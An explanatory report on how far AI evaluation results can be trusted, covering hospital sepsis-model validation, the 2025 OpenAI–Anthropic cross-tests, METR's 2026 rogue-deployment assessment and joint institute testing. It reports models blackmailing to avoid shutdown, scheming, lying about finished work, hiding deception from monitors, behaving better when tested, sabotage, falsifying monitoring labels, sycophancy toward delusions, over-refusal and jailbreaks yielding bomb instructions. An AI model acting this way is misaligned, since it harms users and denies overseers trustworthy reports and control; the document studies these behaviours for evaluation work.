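Hospitals have more experience with this problem. Epic, which sells patient-record software, developed a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers measure such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

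Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and got 0.65. The results varied enormously between hospitals, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

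Epic's figures may have been accurate for its three sites and still a poor guide to other hospitals. Outside studies sometimes produce results close to a developer's own. Epic reported 0.73 for a different model, which predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital, and five outside studies gave a combined figure of 0.70.

After the outside studies of the sepsis model, Epic built a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, much higher than the outside studies found for the first version. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model raised many false alarms, so the paper advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients. A hospital can't infer how well the model will work for it from the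 developer's average, even if that average is trustworthy.

### Why companies' own results still deserve weight

Companies have good reasons to want accurate results, at least for their own use. A company that wrongly concludes that its product works may face angry customers, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Developers interviewed by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues mentioned compliance and reducing risk as reasons to test. They reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and one interviewee linked companies' focus on toxic output to fear of reputational harm.

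The same fear can stop a company from publishing what it finds. Testing can reduce a company's liability by finding dangers it can fix, but may also increase it by creating a record that someone could use against the company. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Even so, companies do publish findings that make them look bad. According to Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI's evaluation team showed in a report that models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could reproduce answers from a well-known programming benchmark when given only a task's ID number. In April 2026, Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model. According to Kili Technology, the report included an outside evaluator's finding that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model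 the evaluator had studied. OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A result that hurts the company is more believable than one that helps it, because the company had no incentive to produce it. How much more believable depends on how much it hurts. OpenAI's finding about the programming benchmark applied to its competitors' models too, so admitting it did OpenAI little harm relative to them. But announcing that a model had reached a Critical threshold meant having to show that the safeguards were good enough.

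Companies are also more careful when outsiders can check their results. Anyone with access to a model can run GPQA Diamond, so a developer that inflated its score would probably get caught, which may be one reason the eight scores held up so well. This pressure is much weaker for private tests of dangerous abilities, which outsiders usually can't repeat. Some sellers try to prevent outside checks. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

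## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exchange as the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed. Dataconomy (2025) called the collaboration noteworthy because OpenAI's programmers had reportedly used Claude while developing new GPT models, allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

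OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can work with or without this step, and OpenAI usually left it on. All six models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products customers used. OpenAI looked for the kinds of bad behaviour a model might attempt, and didn't try to estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use.

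### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI put its own four models through the same tests, so its report compares all six.

| Test | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Password Protection | Keep a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Conflicting instructions | Follow the operator's rules when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models beat o3 |
| StrongREJECT | Refuse disguised harmful requests | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models |
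| Mathematics tutor | Guide a student without giving the answer | o3 and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did best |
| Factual questions without web search | Answer correctly or decline | Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | Finish a task without cheating or lying | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming |

The first two tests concern the "instruction hierarchy", the order in which a model should obey instructions. A business that builds a chatbot puts its rules in a system message, and users shouldn't be able to override them. In the password test, one user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell the password, and Opus 4 wrote one that spelled "mushroom" instead. Three models scored perfectly, so this test can't show which of them resists best. On OpenAI's harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly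 beat o3 and o4-mini but still made odd mistakes. In one case, Opus 4 recognised the trick, decided to reveal nothing, and then printed the password while explaining its decision.

Claude's lead on conflicting instructions is less impressive than it looks. Human testers had found the prompts by probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude, so they will miss weaknesses that only Claude has. The scoring was also flawed. When the system message told the model to speak only in poems and a user described a possible allergic reaction, every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice, which the test counted as a failure even though OpenAI agreed it was the right thing to do.

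StrongREJECT consists of 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. An AI grader scores how harmful each answer is, and the main score is based on the worst 10% of attempts, or roughly 120 out of 1,200. Using only the worst attempts makes sense if the concern is a determined attacker, but it also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a model gives 30 harmful answers and the grader marks each answer as harmful or harmless, the model should score 0.75, because 90 of its worst 120 answers were harmless. If the grader also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers, about 35 more of the worst 120 will be marked harmful, and the score will drop to 0.46.

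OpenAI's staff found many grading mistakes when they read the answers. In one test, a landlord asked for a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused and then listed lawful ways to choose tenants, but failed Opus 4, which gave similar lawful advice without the blunt refusal. The Claude models often declined in this softer way, so they lost more marks to grading errors. OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

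Some differences between the models remained. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests phrased as history, such as asking which tactics for promoting racism had worked "in the past". o3 resisted these better but had more trouble with encoded text. The Claude models also resisted some attacks in less widely used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them. That protection could disappear as a model's language skills improve.

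The tutor test used ordinary persuasion. The most effective prompt was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, and it worked on all but one of the seven versions tested. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the comparison. With one included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Excluding them made the comparison more equal, but the results didn't reflect protection available to customers of OpenAI's models.

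In the hallucination tests, models answered factual questions from memory. The Claude models made few false statements, largely because they declined so many questions. On one of the two tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, one that answers all 1,000 questions gets 500 right and 500 wrong, while one that declines 700 gets 150 right and 150 wrong. The second model would probably be better for checking drug doses, and the first for a pub quiz. These results are a poor guide to products with web search, since models do extremely well on these questions when they can look up the answers.

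OpenAI designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Each model went through 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and then faced a situation where using it would produce a much better result. In another, it had an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model's scheming rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%, because an average can hide differences between scenarios. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other twelve would average 7.7%, the same as a model that schemed in 7.7% of runs in every scenario.

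The two companies' models did almost equally well on the scheming tests, even though OpenAI had developed the scenarios against its own o3-mini. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did similarly badly. The models differed more in their written reasoning, where o3 usually stated openly that it planned to lie. Opus 4 tended to lie without using such words, which would make its deception harder for a monitor to catch. Both models sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. In separate research on simulated workplaces, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, so the scheming rates measured here may be too low.

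### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic concentrated on longer interactions. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the company's report, describes three methods. Agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations in unusual settings. Another agent ran 50 autonomous investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Staff also built fictional scenarios by hand that gave a model the chance to do something harmful, such as leaking documents or blackmailing someone.

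GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. In one example from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, questions about security at sporting events led GPT-4.1 to provide explosive formulas and circuit diagrams for bomb timers. A system message, which ChatGPT users couldn't normally write, had encouraged the model to comply. Accounts differ on how much persuasion the models needed. IBTimes UK reports that a direct request was usually enough, while heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* describes a lot of repetition and flimsy excuses, such as claiming to do research to prevent harm.

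All the models showed some sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. In the worst cases, models went along with users' delusions. When a simulated user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication claimed to put out streetlights by walking under them, GPT-4.1 replied that it was honoured to witness the discovery. o3 accepted a cancer patient's belief that an oncologist was poisoning them, and advised on gathering evidence. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4 went along with delusions most, often after objecting at first.

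Anthropic tested the models for self-preservation by putting them in scenarios where they could keep running by blackmailing the person in charge. Every model tried it at least sometimes. According to IBTimes UK, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The scenarios gave the models a strong motive and a clear opportunity, so these rates don't predict how often models would attempt blackmail in a real workplace.

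Anthropic also tested covert sabotage, using a set of tasks called SHADE-Arena. The Claude models succeeded most often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. After allowing for this, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage. Anthropic found no model severely misaligned, and it judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. Because this comparison favours Anthropic's competitor, it deserves more trust than it would if OpenAI had published it.

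### How the choice of test changed the result

The two reports give different impressions of o4-mini. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests it was about as robust as o3, and VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks. But in Anthropic's longer conversations it was among the models most willing to help with serious crimes. Both results could be right, because StrongREJECT measures whether a model refuses a harmful question that has been disguised, while Anthropic's test measured what the model did when its instructions encouraged it to help.

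Each company also found that the other's models refused too much. OpenAI criticised the Claude models for declining factual questions. Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in a set of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Reading only one report could lead someone to the wrong conclusion about which company's models were more cautious.

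Anthropic knew OpenAI's models less well than its own, which made its comparison less fair in several ways. It had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known tendencies, so they may have missed situations more likely to lead an OpenAI model to blackmail. But most of its tests gave models their tools through a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini. Some tests depended on writing the first words of a model's answer for it, which outsiders couldn't do through OpenAI's API. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations. Some of these problems would make OpenAI's models look better and others worse, and nobody can work out the net effect from the published scores.

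The difference between GPT-4o and o3 on misuse is easier to trust. Both are OpenAI models, so Anthropic tested both as an outsider, and GPT-4o also did much worse than o3 in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests.

### What the companies learned

OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. It also valued having its models checked in areas it doesn't usually test, such as whistleblowing and spirituality. It took the exercise as confirmation that reasoning makes models safer, but the evidence is mixed, because o4-mini did poorly on misuse and Opus 4 did better on scheming tests without reasoning than with it.

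Anthropic was not very worried that any of the models would carry out high-stakes sabotage or escape human control. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. For future work, it emphasised publishing test materials so that people could use them without a special arrangement between developers.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardised software would help next time. The companies had not agreed on a shared protocol, and each used its own private tests, scoring and settings. OpenAI's later guidance for outside evaluations advises fixing the tasks, scoring and budget in a controlled comparison, and using the same tools or a standard set chosen in advance. OpenAI's comparison of the six models only partly met this standard, given the trouble with message formats. The two companies did not run the same test in the exchange, so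 it is unclear whether Anthropic would have got the scores that OpenAI reported.

### Since 2025

The scores were already going out of date when the companies published them. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, reporting substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Several generations have followed, up to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the 2025 results are not a sound basis for choosing between the companies' current models.

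Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second exchange up to July 2026. It lists two tools that Anthropic released for anyone to use, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December. Petri uses AI agents to build test situations for other models, much as Anthropic's agents did in the exchange. A new version in January 2026 added 70 scenarios. Outsiders can use tools like these to test several companies' models without asking each company to take part.

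Anthropic has also kept testing competitors' models on its own. In July 2026, it published simulations covering 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The case studies included models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. This work covered more companies than the 2025 exercise, but it wasn't reciprocal. Anthropic chose all the tests, including those for its own models, and no competitor contributed tests that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

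## How does one outside evaluator assess several companies in the same way?

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each relied on tests it had developed around its own models. An outside evaluator can avoid that problem by asking every company the same questions. METR, a nonprofit, tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

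METR studied the AI agents that these companies use in their own work, including a lot of engineering. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It split the question into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

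### From agreement to publication

METR first had to agree terms with each company. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised it on the pilot's structure and the agreements. A company could drop out silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

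Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. All four also supplied non-public information on the same topics: what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how the pace of progress was changing.

METR now held confidential information from four competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published the day after the assessment began, describes its precautions. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

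METR chose how to test the models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges among the evidence on the models' abilities. On one benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

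To judge motive, METR collected incidents of agents misbehaving from public documents such as system cards, from the companies' private reports, and from its own tests, where agents had cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much the agent had tried to hide. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour, which would include the blackmail scenarios Anthropic used in 2025.

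METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have a fact removed or made anonymous. METR then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long. It sent the companies a draft one week before planned publication to notify them, not to get their approval. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

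METR flagged a company's redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to the report's conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It stated that the companies had otherwise removed nothing important to those conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made one robust enough to survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

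### What a common procedure adds

Using the same procedure at every company helps an evaluator tell whether a problem is widespread or specific to one company. Suppose agents at one company often claim to have finished work that they haven't done. The fault might be caused by that company's training methods, or it might be common to current AI agents. If an evaluator looks for it in the same way at four companies and finds it at all of them, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Four separate system cards are weaker evidence because each company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as an incident.

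METR could compare the four companies, but in its public report it tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their abilities or safety. The report is therefore little help to readers who want to know which company handles the risk best. The evidence also wasn't completely uniform, because METR included findings from a separate project at Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had initiated that project, and a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing its monitoring systems. METR said it would like to do similar work with other companies.

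The second benefit is that METR could draw conclusions about a whole company. A system card usually describes one model at its release, so it misses any stronger models that the company uses only internally. The risk also depends on how many agents the company runs, what they can access and who monitors them. These factors have little to do with release dates, so METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically. METR says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

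Companies may also disclose more as part of a group. If METR writes that one of four unnamed companies had a certain weakness, the public can't tell which of the four it was, and the other participants can each rule out only themselves. If METR assessed only one company, that company wouldn't have this protection. The protection is far from complete, since a distinctive detail could still identify the company.

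Rivals can also learn from what METR publishes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that competitors find it very difficult, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately. They mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

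### What METR could not establish

METR could check some of the companies' information by testing their models. If a company said its model was poor at a certain kind of task, METR could give the model such tasks. Statements about training are much harder to check. METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because of statements that the companies had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also ran its own experiments on the reasoning, but tests of a finished model can't fully confirm how a company trained it.

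The report also doesn't cover the internal models of companies that didn't take part. xAI and Amazon have given METR access to models in the past, but neither was among the four participating companies. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. An evaluator can do this with publicly available models, but it can't see which models those companies use internally or how they supervise them.

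Letting companies withdraw without disclosure creates a less visible gap. Suppose five companies join an assessment, each has a 20% chance of having a serious problem it wants to hide, and every company with such a problem withdraws. The published report would never include a serious problem, despite a 67% chance that at least one of the five had one (1 − 0.8⁵). METR's report included some uncomfortable conclusions about the companies that stayed, so the selection can't have been this severe, but readers can't tell whether any company left.

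Finally, the assessment was slow relative to how fast models change. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended on 16 March. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, shows further work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems after May but nothing comparable on Google's or Meta's up to early November.

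### Did METR go easy on the companies?

METR depends on companies for access, and it disclosed how this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships, and it objected to redactions only when it thought it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, but said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

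A commenter on METR's summary thought these admissions might be the most important part of the report, because "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This seems right for a voluntary scheme. METR can't do the work without access, but a company that drops out can still publish its own tests.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's September promise to embed outside evaluators such as METR, but the objections apply to the pilot too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

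METR relies on donations, says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it can't remove. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. But donations don't give METR any power over a company. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

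Cotra's essay offers a different defence. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, so Cotra wants investigators to focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evidence themselves and notice if an evaluator had been too friendly. This answers the worry about social ties well, provided that companies let the evaluator publish it.

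### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. But in the next exercise it lists, from August to October, it worked only with Anthropic and focused on one question.

| | February–March 2026 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | How much is AI speeding up AI research? |
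| Material from the company | Access to internal models, non-public information | Internal data, a private risk report, about 15 staff interviews |
| What the company could redact | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | That nothing else important was missing, except where noted | Which important evidence it could and could not discuss |

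According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees, a form of embedded assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

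From this exercise, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material, and it did so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. By Cotra's standard this is a serious weakness,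 because outside scientists have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

METR published another review of Anthropic's work in the same period, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. An evaluator with deeper access will probably face more redactions, even if its terms are better, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how free the evaluator was.

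Deeper access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put AI's speed-up of its research at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

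METR gave up the chance to compare companies' internal data, which made one of its results harder to interpret. Its estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 was 1.9 when it used Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Internal data from those companies could help to decide between these explanations. METR has since published a proposal for how developers could work with it, with separate guidance on analysing internal incidents, control of agents and the acceleration of AI research.

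## Do different organisations get the same result from the same protocol?

METR used one procedure at four companies, but it did all the testing itself. Several organisations have to run a protocol and compare their results to find out how robust it is. The best evidence comes from three joint exercises by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025).

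### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in October and November 2024. Institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions to catch models that make things up.

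| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes first showed the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore's score was still 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much it let the model write. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no marks, even if its mathematics is correct. After the institutes fixed these differences, the US and Singapore scores were 0.2 points apart.

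The gap in reading scores, by contrast, came from the prompts, which the institutes had deliberately written differently to see how much it mattered. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the UK gave only basic ones. The US score was more than nine points higher. The UK measured what the model does with little help and the US measured something closer to its best performance, so neither score is a mistake.

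The agreement on mathematics is encouraging, but the institutes looked for faults because their scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on a score that was too low and had much less reason to check it.

### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose two testers run the same protocol on the same model with 200 items each, and one gets 62% while the other gets 70%. If they used different items, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200), or about 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference is about −1 to 17 points. This includes zero, so the second tester may just have drawn easier items.

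If both testers used the same 200 items, neither had an easier set, and they can compare results item by item. The first tester counted 124 correct answers and the second 140. Only items with different results for the two testers contribute to the difference. Suppose there were 32 of these, 24 correct only for the second tester and 8 correct only for the first. The difference is still 16 items out of 200, or 8 points, but its standard error is now √(32 − 16² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, or about 2.8 points. The interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

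| Items with different results | Correct only for second tester | Correct only for first tester | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 8 | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| 60 | 38 | 22 | 0.5 to 15.5 |
| 90 | 53 | 37 | −1.2 to 17.2 |

Pairing helps most when the testers get the same result on most items. When 90 results differ, pairing is barely better than using separate items.

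Pairing helps the testers choose which transcripts to read first, but it can't establish why the scores differ. If the second tester's extra correct answers are mostly long ones, for example, the first tester may have set the length limit too low.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. In December 2024, the US and UK institutes each used their own tests to evaluate OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges in the US set, compared with 35% for the best of the older models tested alongside it. In the UK's set of 47 challenges, o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, while the best older model solved 46%. A reader who saw only one institute's results would not have known that the evidence was mixed.

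In the US test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that its closest rival solved. Three of the other four were solved by no other model. If the two models were equally good, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would still happen one time in eight.

### What moved the scores in the later exercises

The next two exercises were larger and focused on which choices change a result. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, in slightly different computing environments.

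Translation changed some of the test prompts. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word closer to "copy", which makes the request sound more innocent. Another prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello", but the Malay version misspelled it as "Helo", and the model refused because it didn't recognise an English word. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, and the rest to differences between the human markers. But some of the differences in the models' answers may come from changes to the prompts in translation.

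An AI grader scored the answers, and people then checked them. The two disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. Most often, the model had opened with a warning but then given the harmful information, and the grader had treated the warning as enough. In one French case, the password was "Delta012". The model said it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", and the grader counted this as keeping the secret.

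In the Japanese results, people judged 81 of one model's answers to 400 prompts unacceptable, but the grader flagged only 41 of them. For the other model, people found 30 and the grader flagged 11. The grader raised no false alarms for either model, so it would have reported unacceptable answers at roughly half the rate people found for the first model and about a third for the second. It would also have put the models 7.5 percentage points apart, when people put them almost 13 points apart. Even these figures may overstate the grader's accuracy, because the human markers could see its verdicts, which may have influenced them.

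The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people disagreed with the two AI graders more often than in the previous exercise, at rates of 15–36% for one grader and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. Agents are harder to grade because a grader has to follow a series of actions. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people usually failed it because it had started the task, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

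The institutes also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. This made some safety scores misleading. One model seemed to resist malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that examined the results thought it was just worse at carrying them out. They expected the model to become less safe in Farsi as its language skills improved.

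The UK led the other part, on cybersecurity. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models, Models E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier ones. They gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time. Removing a single tool or adding instructions on how to reason had no significant effect. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made a difference for only one model. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their analysis but Model F in their key findings. Model E is more likely to be right, because Model F had other settings that limited its choice of words.

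Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) produced almost no extra successes, even though the model ran out of budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges. This suggests it used most of its budget unproductively. The result doesn't carry over to stronger models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK test of longer cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A shared protocol with a fixed budget could therefore underestimate a strong model even if it measures a weak one accurately.

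Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one easier challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Three institutes that used the same faulty task would probably all get the same low score, so their agreement would not show that the score was correct.

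### What the Network has agreed

The Network's members built on this work in their first best-practice document, completed in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), presents the document as guidance for third-party evaluators.

The flaw-finding example covered much of the document's advice, such as keeping tuning items separate and checking AI graders against human judgement. The document also advises evaluators to decide what a test is for before choosing it, try a small run before a full one, and read transcripts for signs that a model has cheated or misunderstood the task.

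The Network also advises evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a badly configured model. But an evaluator who looks for errors only after disagreeing with the developer will tend towards agreeing with the developer, so it would be safer to check some matching results just as carefully.

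The document covers only automated tests of ability that use existing benchmarks. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, nor does it cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also leaves most questions about agents to other guidance, although the Network plans to work on agents next. Most of the tests that decide whether a frontier model has crossed a dangerous threshold are among those excluded.

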